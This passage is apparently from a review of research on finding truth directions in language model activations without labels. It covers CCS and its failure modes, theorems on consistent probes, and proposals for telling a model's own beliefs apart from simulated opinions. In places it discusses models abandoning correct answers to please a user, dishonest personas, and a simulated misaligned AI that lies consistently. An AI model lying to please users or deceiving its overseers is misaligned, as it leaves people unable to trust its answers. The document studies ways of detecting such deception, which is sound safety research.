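A general truth direction may exist even if a probe fails on a new kind of statement, because the probe may have learned a mixture of that direction and something particular to its training data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that models contain both, along with directions that work for some kinds of truth but not others.

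Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the other four, but these probes did little better than chance on two sets of lies. In one set, the model abandons its original answer to a science question after the user claims to be an expert and prefers a different answer. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the data did about as well on each set as the best separate probe.

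A linear direction that covers all these cases exists, but it may not represent truth in the sense Burns needs. In the set with the dishonest persona, Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies because the user expects false ones. A probe that does well there must rate "Paris is in France" as dishonest, so it comes closer to detecting whether the model is doing what the user expects than whether the statement is correct. Finding the direction also required labels from every kind of data, which researchers would not have for questions that humans can't answer.

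Ying and colleagues also isolated several orthogonal general directions, each of which classified all the kinds of statement well. Changing the activations along a general direction slightly lowered the model's confidence in correct answers, while changing them along directions specific to one kind of statement raised it. So the direction that generalizes best may not be the one the model uses to produce its answers.

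Fine-tuning had a larger effect than a nearly ninefold increase in size. In the base versions of both the 8B and 70B Llama models, probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on the lies told to please a user. In the chat versions, the AUC fell to 0.59 for the 8B model and 0.62 for the 70B model. Training a model to be a chat assistant apparently made it represent this kind of lie less like other falsehoods.

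### Does the form get simpler?

None of these tests directly shows whether a model that knows more stores truth more simply. Vicidomini, an independent researcher, tried to measure this in 14 small models, using pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The method takes the difference between the activations for the two sentences in each pair, then uses the most prominent direction among these differences as the truth axis, much like the PCA method that Burns and colleagues tried.

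The axis itself doesn't depend on labels. If d is the difference for one pair, swapping the two sentences turns it into −d, but the method uses only the products of d's entries, which stay the same. However, the person who writes the pairs has to know which sentence is true, and Vicidomini used labels to choose the layer and to decide which end of the axis means "true".

Vicidomini used 250 pairs from CounterFact to compare this axis with a linear probe trained on labels. Vicidomini also had each model complete 200 factual prompts to estimate how much it knew. The table gives the AUC of both methods for the families with more than one comparable model.

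| Model | Facts known | Truth axis | Trained probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.051 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Granite 1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite 3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |
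| Gemma 2 2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |

Accuracy improves with size for both methods in Qwen, Llama and Granite. The gap shrinks as the model knows more only in Llama and among the larger Qwen models, though Vicidomini claims that it does so within each family. It grows slightly from the smallest Qwen model to the next and from the smaller Granite model to the larger. The instruction-tuned Gemma completed fewer facts than the base version but has a far smaller gap.

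A large gap means that the direction that best separates true from false isn't the most prominent one. Truth can be perfectly linear and still be hard to find without labels because something else stands out more. Vicidomini interprets a large gap as a sign that truth is spread over more dimensions when a model knows less. The gap doesn't quite measure that, because the trained probe is linear too and so also reads a single direction.

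This makes Vicidomini's results more relevant to label-free methods. When Vicidomini mixed CounterFact with questions from TruthfulQA, the gap for Qwen2.5 1.5B rose from 0.062 to 0.203, so a varied set of questions made the truth direction much harder to find. The gap almost disappeared when Vicidomini left out the full stop and took the activations at the answer. Schouten and Bloem had also found that PCA worked better at the answer than at the full stop. Vicidomini suspects that the axis found at the answer partly reflects which word the answer is, not only the model's judgement of it.

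### Would a nonlinear probe help?

If truth isn't stored as a direction, a researcher could replace the linear probe with a small neural network. Suppose a model stores whether a statement contains a negation, along with a feature that is positive for true affirmative statements and false negated ones, and negative otherwise. No weighted sum of the two separates true statements from false ones, but their product does if affirmative statements count as +1 and negated ones as −1. Even a small network can learn to compute that product.

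There is little sign so far that current models require more complex probes. Bao and colleagues compared four probes, including a small neural network, and found only negligible differences between them from Llama 2 13B Chat onwards. Haller and colleagues tested linear and nonlinear probes on Llama 3.1 8B using simple statements. As the wording became less familiar, the AUC of both probes fell at nearly the same rate (slopes of −0.43 and −0.46). However, Poulis and colleagues, who used only linear probes on the last token, acknowledge that the truth of harder statements might be stored nonlinearly or spread over several tokens.

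A more flexible probe trained with labels mainly risks overfitting, which a test on new statements can reveal. Training without labels also gives it more ways to satisfy the consistency rule while giving wrong answers. Suppose a model stores truth along one direction and topic along another, with history at +1 and science at −1. A network that multiplies the two will give the right answers in history and exactly the wrong ones in science. Both halves of every contrast pair have the same topic, so they still get confident and opposite values, and the CCS loss is as low as it would be for truth. A linear probe can only add the topic to the truth value, which moves both halves of a pair in the same direction and makes them less consistent.

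If a network can tell 20 topics apart, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to choose which topics have true and false reversed. Only two are useful. One gets every topic right, and the other gets every topic wrong, which a researcher can correct by swapping the labels "true" and "false". For ordinary questions, a few known answers in each topic would show which topics are reversed, but there would be no known answers in a topic where every question is too hard for humans to answer.

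## Why logical consistency does not single out the model's own beliefs

A small neural network can reverse true and false for some topics and still get as low a CCS loss as a network that is right about everything. More generally, Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe can reach the lowest possible loss while predicting any yes-or-no property of the questions, including properties unrelated to truth.

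### Every yes-or-no property has a perfect probe

Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question q. According to Theorem 1, some probe has the lowest possible CCS loss and predicts "Yes" exactly when h(q) = 1. The proof consists of writing that probe down,

p⁺ = h(q), p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

and putting it into the formulas for CCS:

- The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency loss is 0.
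- One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is 0.
- The prediction is ½[h(q) + 1 − (1 − h(q))], which equals h(q).

Neither loss can be negative, so no probe does better. In the table, h is 1 if the question starts with "Is".

| Question | Correct answer | h | p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is grass purple? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
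| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

This probe has zero loss even though it gets half of the questions wrong. Each of the 16 ways to answer four yes-or-no questions has a probe with zero loss, but only the correct set of answers and its exact opposite are useful.

Theorem 2 covers real probes, which never output exactly 0 or 1 because the function σ only approaches those values. It shows that any probe can be changed to make any chosen set of predictions without changing its symmetric confidence loss. Wherever the probe disagrees with the chosen prediction, each of its two probabilities is replaced by 1 minus its value. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the loss stays the same because the sums, 1.1 and 0.9, are both 0.1 away from 1 and the confidence term is symmetric.

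CCS sorts statements into two groups, but it was already known not to determine which group contains the true ones. One bit of information resolves that ambiguity. Theorem 2 shows that the loss leaves the same ambiguity for every question separately, so resolving it would take one bit per question, which amounts to labelling the whole dataset.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems prove only that these probes exist, not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. A linear probe can follow the rule about "Is" only if the activations contain a suitable direction. Which probe CCS finds depends on its inductive biases, meaning whatever leads training to one solution over others with equally low loss. These biases may depend on the prompt, the model and the training procedure, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no good argument that they favour knowledge.

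Burns relied on more than the loss. He also expected few features inside a real network to be logically consistent. The theorems do not rule this out, so a lot depends on how many consistent features the restriction to linear probes excludes.

### How many directions are consistent

A commenter under Burns's post gave an example in which logical consistency hardly narrows the choice of direction. Suppose a model has d activations and stores d facts, each along its own axis. With three facts, the activations are (1, 0, 0) for the first, (0, 1, 0) for the second and (0, 0, 1) for the third, and negating a fact flips the sign of its activations. The direction (1, −1, 1) gives the first and third facts a score of 1 and their negations −1, but it gives the second fact −1 and its negation 1. Every statement and its negation get confident and opposite scores, even though the second fact is scored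 as false and its negation as true.

Any other list of plus and minus ones is also a linear direction and works equally well. There are 2³ = 8 such directions for three facts and 2ᵈ for d facts, one for every possible opinion about which facts are true.

The commenter thought this encoding unlikely, but suspected that real networks store facts in groups, such as claims that one political party accepts and another rejects. If each group has its own truth direction, a linear probe can add some directions and subtract others, which reverses its answers for the subtracted groups. Ying and colleagues found that some truth directions work only for certain kinds of statement, which makes this more plausible. Another commenter objected that a network has too few weights to contain exponentially many features, but the example counts directions that CCS cannot tell apart, and a model need not use them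 all.

A shortage of data can have the same effect even if the model stores facts quite differently. The following calculation does not come from any of the works discussed here, but it needs only linear algebra. Suppose there are n contrast pairs and we want a linear probe to give an arbitrary set of answers. Set b to 0 and look for a θ with

θ · φ̃(xᵢ⁺) = tᵢ and θ · φ̃(xᵢ⁻) = −tᵢ

for every pair i, where tᵢ is a large positive number if the chosen answer is "Yes" and a large negative one if it is "No". The two probabilities then add up to exactly 1, and one of them is close to 0, so the loss is almost zero.

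This gives 2n equations for the d numbers in θ. Normalization makes the activations of each group add up to zero, so one equation in each group follows from the rest, provided that the tᵢ also add up to zero. We can always choose them that way if the answers include at least one "Yes" and one "No". That leaves 2n − 2 equations. Unless the activations line up in some special way, a solution exists whenever

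n ≤ d/2 + 1

A linear probe can fit every labelling except "Yes" to everything and "No" to everything if there are fewer pairs than about half the number of activations. GPT-J has 4,096 activations per layer, so its limit is 2,049 pairs, far above the 600 questions Burns and colleagues trained on from most datasets. UnifiedQA has 1,024 activations, so its limit is 513 pairs, slightly below 600.

CCS still did better than chance on both models, so training does not pick a labelling at random. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and very little along most others, and an arbitrary labelling usually needs very large weights on the directions with little variation. A search that starts from small weights and takes small steps tends to find the directions with the most variation first. But overfitting was a problem. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that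 without weight decay, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small, the loss on new questions got much worse and accuracy got somewhat worse.

Larger models are usually wider, so they need more data. The limit is 2,049 pairs for Llama 3.1 8B and 4,097 for the 70B version, which has twice as many activations per layer. Unlabelled questions are easy to get, and researchers can check for overfitting without knowing any answers by computing the loss on held-out pairs. Burns suggests that researchers could include the superhuman questions in the training data, but if there are only a few hundred, the loss puts almost no constraint on their answers.

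More data rules out only solutions that fit the existing pairs by chance. If the model's activations contain a record of popular opinion, that record will also be consistent on every new pair, so adding pairs will not exclude it.

### Twenty accurate directions

The 2023 replication seems to confirm that there are many consistent directions. It tested UnifiedQA and GPT-J with ten starting points each and found twenty accurate CCS directions at right angles to each other. Combinations of these directions also often had low loss and high accuracy. If each of the twenty can be in or out of a combination, there are 2²⁰ possibilities. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* therefore concludes that picking the right one takes at least 20 bits of information, rather than the few Burns had hoped would be enough.

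That conclusion is too strong if the directions all classify statements the same way. Suppose every true statement has the activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, …, −1). The axes are at right angles, but each separates true from false perfectly, so it doesn't matter which one is picked. In the example with one fact per axis, by contrast, any two of the 2ᵈ directions classify at least one fact differently.

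The accuracies suggest that the replication's directions are closer to the harmless case, at least on ordinary questions. Two probes give different answers to a yes-or-no question only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the first two probes on UnifiedQA, with error rates of 8% and 9%, disagreed on at most 17% of the questions. This limit does not apply to questions that people cannot answer.

One experiment in the replication gives little evidence about how many truth-like features a model has, though Burns saw it as another sign that there was only one. In that experiment, the direction given by the difference between the average activations of true and false statements was removed from the data. Afterwards, both CCS and supervised probes did no better than chance. But a reader got the same result with artificial data in which two separate directions each predicted the answer. Removing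 the difference between the averages makes many kinds of data hard to separate with a linear probe.

### Features planted in the prompt

To test whether label-free methods find the wrong feature in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added such a feature to the prompts. They used three models: Chinchilla (with activations from layer 30), T5-11B (11 billion weights), and T5-FLAN-XXL (a version of T5-11B that Google fine-tuned to follow instructions). They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, which sorts the differences between the halves of each pair into two clusters. They ran each method from 50 random seeds, which determine its starting point, and reported every run, not only the one with the lowest loss.

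In the simplest experiment, each prompt asked whether a film review was positive or negative, gave one of the two answers, and ended with "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. The second experiment replaced these words with an opinion. Each prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, quoted the review, and added at random either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative".

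A third experiment left Alice's opinion implicit. The task was to choose which of two topics an encyclopedia entry was about, and half of the entries were about companies. The prompt contained three solved examples, which showed that Alice answers correctly except when the topic is a company, because she opposes capitalism. It then gave a new entry and one of the two answers.

The table shows what the methods predicted on Chinchilla.

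| Added feature | Task | CCS | PCA and k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | Film reviews | The word, in many of the runs | The word |
| Random word | Encyclopedia topics | The topic in some runs, the word in others | Mostly the topic |
| Alice's stated opinion | Film reviews | Alice's opinion | Alice's opinion |
| Alice's implied opinion | Encyclopedia topics | Alice's answer about companies in almost half of the runs | The topic |

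All three methods predicted the sentiment of the film reviews well until random words were added, when they fell to chance. CCS often predicted which word had been added, "Banana" or "Shed", with 100% accuracy. Two runs of CCS on the same data could find entirely different features, depending only on the random starting point.

Alice's implied opinion affected PCA and k-means less than it affected CCS. Both methods also matched or beat CCS on Chinchilla with ordinary prompts, and their results varied much less between runs. When Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS and PCA question by question, the two agreed more often than their accuracies alone would predict, which is further evidence that the consistency rule contributes little. Alice's views could still have misled PCA. A plot of the activations showed four clusters, divided by the right answer and by Alice's answer, so a small change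 in the relative prominence of these two divisions could have led PCA to pick out Alice's answer instead of the right one.

One sentence about Alice's opinion was enough to mislead the methods on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but on the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL the effect became clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion about five times. The implied opinion had little effect on that model. Since T5-FLAN-XXL and T5-11B are the same size, the fine-tuning probably made the right answer more prominent. The experiments do not show how size affects the results, because Chinchilla also differs from T5 in design.

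It may seem odd that a method can pick up the last word of the prompt at all. Both halves of a contrast pair end with the same word, so a direction that only recorded "Banana" would give both halves the same value. To predict the word, a linear method needs a direction that depends on the word and the answer together. Suppose that some direction has these values:

| | "Banana" | "Shed" |
|---|---|---|
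| Answer "positive" | 1 | −1 |
| Answer "negative" | −1 | 1 |

The "positive" half then scores higher for every "Banana" review, and the "negative" half scores higher for every "Shed" review. Normalization does not remove this pattern because half of the "positive" statements lie at 1 and half at −1, so their average is already 0. PCA and k-means predicted the word well, so Chinchilla's activations must contain a feature of this kind. Truth has the same structure, since a statement is true if "positive" follows a favourable review or "negative" follows an unfavourable one. A normalization that removed every feature with this structure would also remove truth.

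### Are these failures artificial?

Farquhar and colleagues concede that real datasets are unlikely to contain a feature as artificial as the word "Banana" added to half of the questions, and they expect future methods to avoid the most trivial distractions.

The experiments with Alice are more realistic but harder to interpret. In the second experiment, the word "positive" or "negative" appears once in Alice's opinion and once in the answer. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probe may detect only whether the two words match, and not track anyone's beliefs. Word matching cannot explain the third experiment, because Alice has not given an opinion on the final entry.

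In the third experiment, each answer begins with "Alice says". If Alice always answers wrongly about companies, the sentence with the wrong topic is literally true. A probe that predicts her answer may have judged the sentence correctly, even though it gets the topic wrong. The prompt in the second experiment is also ambiguous, since it asks what "you" think after stating that everyone copies Alice. These results are therefore weaker evidence that CCS confuses truth with belief than they first appear. They still show a practical danger, because a researcher who wants to know about the world may instead get an accurate prediction of what a speaker will say.

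Some failures also occur without anyone planting them. On COPA, for example, Schouten and Bloem found that sentiment was more prominent than truth. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested label-free methods on three realistic challenges, and no method did reliably well on all three.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested prompts that a researcher might naturally write. They gave Chinchilla TruthfulQA questions with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. A second prompt added an instruction to take questions literally and avoid common myths, and a third attributed that instruction to a "Professor Smith". On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. On T5-11B, accuracy mostly stayed at chance. T5-FLAN-XXL showed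 no consistent pattern, except that k-means did better with the professor prompt.

An instruction to avoid myths may change what the model computes, much as asking whether a statement is correct changed the truth direction in the experiments by Poulis and colleagues. Farquhar and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that such wording should not matter to a method that detects knowledge. The method might work properly with each prompt and detect a different assessment each time. But finding out which prompt was better required labels. A researcher asking questions that humans can't answer would have no labels, and so could not choose between the sets of answers.

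### A low loss with no knowledge of truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) report the clearest failure without a planted feature. They used LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion weights, and simple statements about science and companies. Each contrast pair was a statement and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Roughly half of the statements were true before negation. They normalized the activations as Burns and colleagues had, and used a small neural network with 100 hidden units as the probe.

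| Layer | Total loss | Accuracy | Average output for plain statements | Average output for negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| Fourth from last | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| Eighth from last | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

All three losses are far below the 0.20 that a constant output would get. In the last layer and the fourth from last, the probe achieved its low loss by learning to detect the word "not", rating almost every plain statement as true and almost every negated one as false. In the remaining layer, it found some other feature, which Levinstein and Herrmann could not connect to truth either.

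The probe's flexibility explains part of this. On normalized training pairs, a linear probe can't rate all the plain statements as true and all the negated ones as false, because the calculation above rules out that labelling. Subtracting each group's average gives both groups the same average, but their distributions may still differ in shape, and a neural network can use that difference. However, Levinstein and Herrmann tried a variety of methods and settings, and accuracy never rose above 57%. A linear probe may have found a different feature with a low loss.

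This result is more worrying than low accuracy with a high loss, because a researcher without labels would see only the loss and would have reason to think the method had worked very well.

### Which features pass the test

The consistency rule does exclude some features. For example, CCS penalizes the polarity direction because its relation to truth reverses under negation, so a true statement and its negation get similar values.

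Levinstein and Herrmann argue that too many features remain. Their main example is the property of being true and commonly believed. For any statement x and any property P, the laws of probability require that

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

so the probabilities behave properly whatever P is. They conclude that checking all the basic laws of probability would eliminate some properties but would not come close to isolating truth.

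The equation is correct, but CCS compares x with the negation of x, not with the statement that x is false or lacks P. For example, the claim that a goldfish can remember things for longer than a few seconds is true but not commonly believed, while its negation is commonly believed but false. A probe for "true and commonly believed" should therefore give both a probability near 0, which produces a consistency loss of about 1. CCS can distinguish this property from "true" if the training questions include some that most people get wrong, but not if they include only facts that everyone knows.

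Another of their examples, "believed by most people", is a more serious alternative. Popular opinion gives the two halves opposite values even in the goldfish example, and so do the opinions of any person or group with a definite view on each question.

Adding more rules of logic may not be enough to single out the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to simulate what other people and systems believe. A simulated expert's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own, so a stricter test of consistency could accept both. In a talk about the work, Farquhar and colleagues suggested looking beyond consistency, for example by checking whether a network stores truth in a structurally different way from other features.

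## Proposals for telling the model's beliefs from other truth-like features

Burns expected CCS to run into this problem with GPT-n, so his December 2022 post proposes using it only to list the candidates, then running further tests to pick the model's belief from the list. The plan rests on four hypotheses:

1. GPT-n will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find and list all of them with something like CCS.
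3. One of them is whether GPT-n takes the input to be true.
4. Researchers can pick out that one without labels.

Burns presented this as a rough sketch and expected some of the hypotheses to turn out wrong in some way.

### How much information the choice takes

A yes-or-no answer that rules out half of the candidates gives one bit of information. Choosing among N candidates therefore takes log₂ N bits, which is 1 bit for two candidates, 3 for eight and 10 for 1,024. Burns usually imagined needing 1 to 3 bits and thought that even 10 probably wouldn't be very different. He thought narrowing the candidates this far might be almost the full problem.

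One correct label can supply a bit if the candidates disagree about the question. Suppose the list contains the model's belief and popular opinion. A correct label on the goldfish question distinguishes them if the model knows the right answer, because the popular answer is the myth. Choosing between the model's belief and the opinion of the best-informed experts also takes only one bit, but even a thousand labels can't supply it if those experts provided the labels and the model agrees with them on every labelled question.

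Even a small number of bits can correspond to too many candidates to list. The commenter who showed that CCS may be unable to tell 2ᵈ directions apart thought that real models probably have so many truth-like directions that choosing one would take hundreds of bits, but that researchers might still find that much information. Since 100 bits correspond to about 10³⁰ candidates, researchers would have to make the extra tests part of the search itself.

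Burns suggested building the list one feature at a time. After finding the first, researchers would search for another that also has a low CCS loss but is decorrelated from the first, meaning that one feature's answers don't help predict the other's. This would avoid counting the same feature repeatedly, which may have happened with the twenty directions in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*.

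However, requiring decorrelation may be too strict. Suppose the model's belief and human opinion agree on 90% of the questions, and each is "Yes" half of the time. Their correlation is then 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a search for an uncorrelated feature would find one and miss the other. To find both, researchers would need a set of questions on which the two disagree about half of the time, which they would probably have to look for among hard questions.

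### How many truth-like features a model uses

Burns expected a short list because he thought a model would compute only useful features. On a random question, it may help to work out whether an answer is true and whether a human would think it is. Working out what Bill Gates in particular would think probably wouldn't help much, unless the prompt asks about him.

Farquhar and colleagues disagree. Different political groups, cultures and famous people contribute to internet text, so features that represent their beliefs would help a model predict it. A model also has room for many such features, because a network can store more features than it has activations by using directions that are only roughly at right angles.

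Both could be right, because a model might be able to represent a thousand worldviews but use only two or three on any one question, and Burns's proposal only requires the number in use to be small. However, the prompt may determine which ones are active. Farquhar and colleagues think it likely that some features appear only with a specific prompt, and they warn that the model's own knowledge may not appear with every prompt. A list of the features active on a given prompt could then be short because it leaves out the model's own belief.

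An experiment could measure how many of these features are active. Researchers would collect questions on which many groups are known to disagree and put them to a model in prompts that mention none of the groups. They would then train a supervised probe on each group's answers and count the groups whose answers the probes can predict on new topics. New topics are needed because a probe could otherwise combine truth with topic, for example by reversing its answer whenever a statement concerns astrology. Researchers would also need to change the activations along each probe's direction and see whether the model's output changes, since a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Repeating the experiment on larger models would show whether the number of active features grows with scale.

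*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* contains something like a small version of this test. Its models, which make systematic errors when the prompt names "Bob", answer correctly when it names "Alice". Before running the experiments, the researchers considered three ways in which a model might represent the two characters' answers:

- Each character's answers are in the activations only when that character is in the prompt.
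- Both characters' answers are always in the activations.
- Only the truth, or the view of some typical character, is always in the activations, and the model adjusts its output to suit the context.

The last of these would be best for Burns's proposal, because the list would be short and would probably include the truth. The results fit the second possibility better. Probes trained on Alice's answers mostly kept predicting them when the prompt named Bob, and probes trained on Bob's answers tended to keep predicting his when the prompt named Alice. The activations therefore contained both sets of answers even though only one was relevant to the prompt. This is weak evidence about ordinary models, because fine-tuning had taught each model these two characters. Bob's errors also follow simple rules. For example, he takes the largest city in a region to be its capital, and a model may represent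 which city is largest for reasons unrelated to Bob.

### Whether the list includes the model's belief

In the online discussion of these methods, one commenter argued that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs of its own, because it only simulates the people who write text. The closest thing to a belief would be an average of human opinions, which the model adjusts to the biases of whoever seems to be writing. The commenter would look for this average about halfway through the layers, before the adjustment. Something more like a belief might appear once developers fine-tune the model to play a consistent, honest assistant.

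If this is right, the third hypothesis fails for a pure text predictor. But Burns's GPT-n can predict news articles that nobody has written yet, which would take more than an average of what people already think. It would need a view of the world that no author had, whether or not we call that view a belief.

### Questions on which people have no opinion

Suppose the list contains only the model's belief and what a human would say. Burns's test for telling them apart uses questions that only a superhuman model can answer, such as whether an untested compound is toxic. The human feature should give both answers a probability of about 0.5, while the belief should give, say, 0.95 to one answer and 0.05 to the other. The confidence loss in CCS already measures this difference. It is 0.25 for the human feature and 0.0025 for the belief.

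A commenter objected that people can be confident and wrong, particularly when they think they have all the relevant information but have missed something subtle or been deceived. For example, a person watching the SmartVault's camera would be sure that the diamond was safe, so a feature that simulates this person would have as high a confidence as the model's own belief. Burns agreed that there are many such cases, but replied that researchers choose the questions and can restrict the test to ones on which people clearly have no opinion. The commenter accepted that this might work.

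The model must also know the answer, or its belief will be undecided too. Researchers can't check which answers it knows, but they could ask many questions and look for a feature that is confident on some of them. That confidence wouldn't prove knowledge, since probes can be overconfident on questions that have no answer. The test also excludes only features that represent human opinion. GPT-n may represent what a superintelligent computer in a novel would say about the compound, and that character would not be undecided.

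### More rules of logic

Another commenter proposed checking which feature obeys more rules of inference, such as modus ponens (if P is true and P implies Q, then Q is true). For example, someone may accept that goldfish can learn to respond to a feeding bell, and that an animal that learns this must remember things for longer than a few seconds, but still insist that goldfish forget within seconds. This person passes the test of negation by consistently denying that goldfish remember for longer, but fails the test of modus ponens.

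For probabilities, the rule becomes

Pr(Q) ≥ Pr(P) + Pr(P implies Q) − 1

A feature that gives each premise a probability of 0.9 must therefore give the conclusion at least 0.8. A feature for popular opinion that gave the conclusion 0.2 would break the rule by a wide margin. Researchers could write similar rules for "and" and "or", then use them to compare the candidates on the list or add them to the CCS loss so that the search takes them into account.

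The commenter assumed that more intelligent agents have more consistent beliefs. If so, a superhuman model's beliefs should break fewer rules than human opinion does. The test might also work against a simulated AI or an imaginary world, because a model gains less from spending computation to remove contradictions from those. Similarly, people find it easier to tell the truth consistently than to keep up a complicated lie.

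Simulated agents can have consistent beliefs too, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, and one of them might be almost identical to the model but wrong about the point in question. A model might simulate such an agent because working out what would follow if it were wrong is a useful way to reason. For example, a model considering whether a compound is toxic may represent in detail a world in which it isn't. Checking for contradictions can't show which of the two worlds is real, because a set of false statements can be as consistent as a set of true ones.

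They also doubt that the model's own beliefs would be very consistent. Computing the probabilities that a fully coherent set of beliefs requires is at least NP-hard, even approximately, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Even a superintelligent system might do without full coherence. Consistency is also hard to test in practice, because probes trained on simple sentences don't reliably work on compound ones. A feature that seems to break a consistency rule may therefore belong to a consistent belief that the probe measured incorrectly.

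### A liar that keeps track of its lies

GPT-n might also represent what a misaligned AI would say, an AI whose aims conflict with its developers'. Such an AI could give a confident answer about the toxic compound and be logically consistent, so Burns sketched another test for this case.

Suppose researchers have found both the model's beliefs and the misaligned AI's statements but don't know which is which. The misaligned AI lies exactly when the two disagree, so the researchers can label every lie without knowing what is true. Burns hypothesizes that this AI has to lie deliberately, and that the simulation of it must therefore contain some record of when it is lying. The researchers would train one classifier to predict the disagreements from the representations of the first candidate, and another from those of the second. If the first classifier were right 95% of the time and the second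 60%, the first candidate would be the misaligned AI's statements.

Burns thought that this liar would not adapt to defeat the test, because GPT-n would be simulating it for unrelated reasons. But his sketch doesn't include a way to separate the representations of two simulations running in the same network. An honest simulation might also keep a record of disagreements, just as an expert on goldfish knows which facts about them most people get wrong. And the test can't detect the near-copy of the model that is honestly mistaken, because that copy tells no lies.

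Farquhar and colleagues find it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of the agents it simulates. A test for that difference would avoid many of these problems, but they spent some time trying to devise one and failed.

### Flagging an input if any view objects

Researchers may not need to know which feature is the model's belief. The commenter who thought that choosing might take hundreds of bits also proposed a cautious rule that treats an input as bad if any plausible candidate says so. For an input x, such as the predicted outcome of a plan, the rule computes

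bad(x) = the highest consistency of any predictor p for which p(x) ≠ p(clearly good inputs)

The search looks for a predictor that separates x from inputs that everyone agrees are good. If it finds a highly consistent one, x is bad under some coherent view, and the rule gives x a high score. If x is good under every coherent view, only inconsistent predictors can separate it from the good inputs, so the score is low.

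In the SmartVault, the thief's plan leaves the camera image unchanged. The human simulator rates the plan as acceptable, but the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, so the rule flags the plan. The rule would also flag a harmless plan in which a device takes the diamond out of view for cleaning, because a person watching the camera would think someone had stolen it. The commenter thought such false alarms might be acceptable in many applications. An AI could then choose plans by their expected benefit minus a large penalty for a high score.

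The cost depends on the number of views. Suppose each view wrongly objects to 1% of good inputs, independently of the others. With k views, the rule flags a share 1 − 0.99ᵏ of all good inputs:

| Number of views | Bits needed to choose one | Good inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2% |
| 8 | 3 | 8% |
| 128 | 7 | 72% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 99.997% |

Real views overlap, so the true figures would be lower. Someone who only needs to choose one feature might manage with a list of 1,024, but a list that long could make the cautious rule useless.

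Without a further restriction, the rule would flag every input, because the theorems about CCS show that a perfectly consistent predictor exists for any way of sorting the questions. The commenter therefore wanted to consider only salient or simple predictors. The claim that the rule never misses a bad input then depends on the model's belief being salient enough to qualify. Too strict a threshold may exclude that belief, while too loose a threshold causes constant false alarms.

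### Cluster normalization

Salience also matters for CCS. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) try to remove features more salient than truth before running CCS.

The experiment with "Banana" and "Shed" shows how their method works. The usual normalization can't remove a direction along which the "positive" halves lie at 1 for "Banana" reviews and at −1 for "Shed" reviews, so cluster normalization adds a step:

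1. For each contrast pair, average the activations of the two halves. Truth and the answer word largely cancel out because they differ between the halves, but "Banana" remains because it is in both.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters by these averages, using an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Normalize the "positive" halves and the "negative" halves separately within each cluster.

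In the "Banana" cluster, all the "positive" halves lie at 1 along the misleading direction, so their average is 1 and subtracting it moves them all to 0. The usual normalization preserves the truth feature only if the data has a good mix of favourable and unfavourable reviews. Here every cluster needs such a mix, and a researcher without labels couldn't easily check that.

The table gives average accuracies in percent for Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Each row shows the result with the usual normalization, then with cluster normalization. The last three rows use a set of claims that includes common misconceptions and the same kinds of prompt that Farquhar and colleagues tried.

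| Experiment | CCS | PCA | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 → 77 | 51 → 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 56 → 77 | 68 → 69 | 85 |
| Plain prompt | 66 → 65 | 66 → 66 | 81 |
| Prompt to avoid myths | 73 → 74 | 79 → 79 | 81 |
| "Professor Smith" prompt | 76 → 76 | 79 → 79 | 81 |

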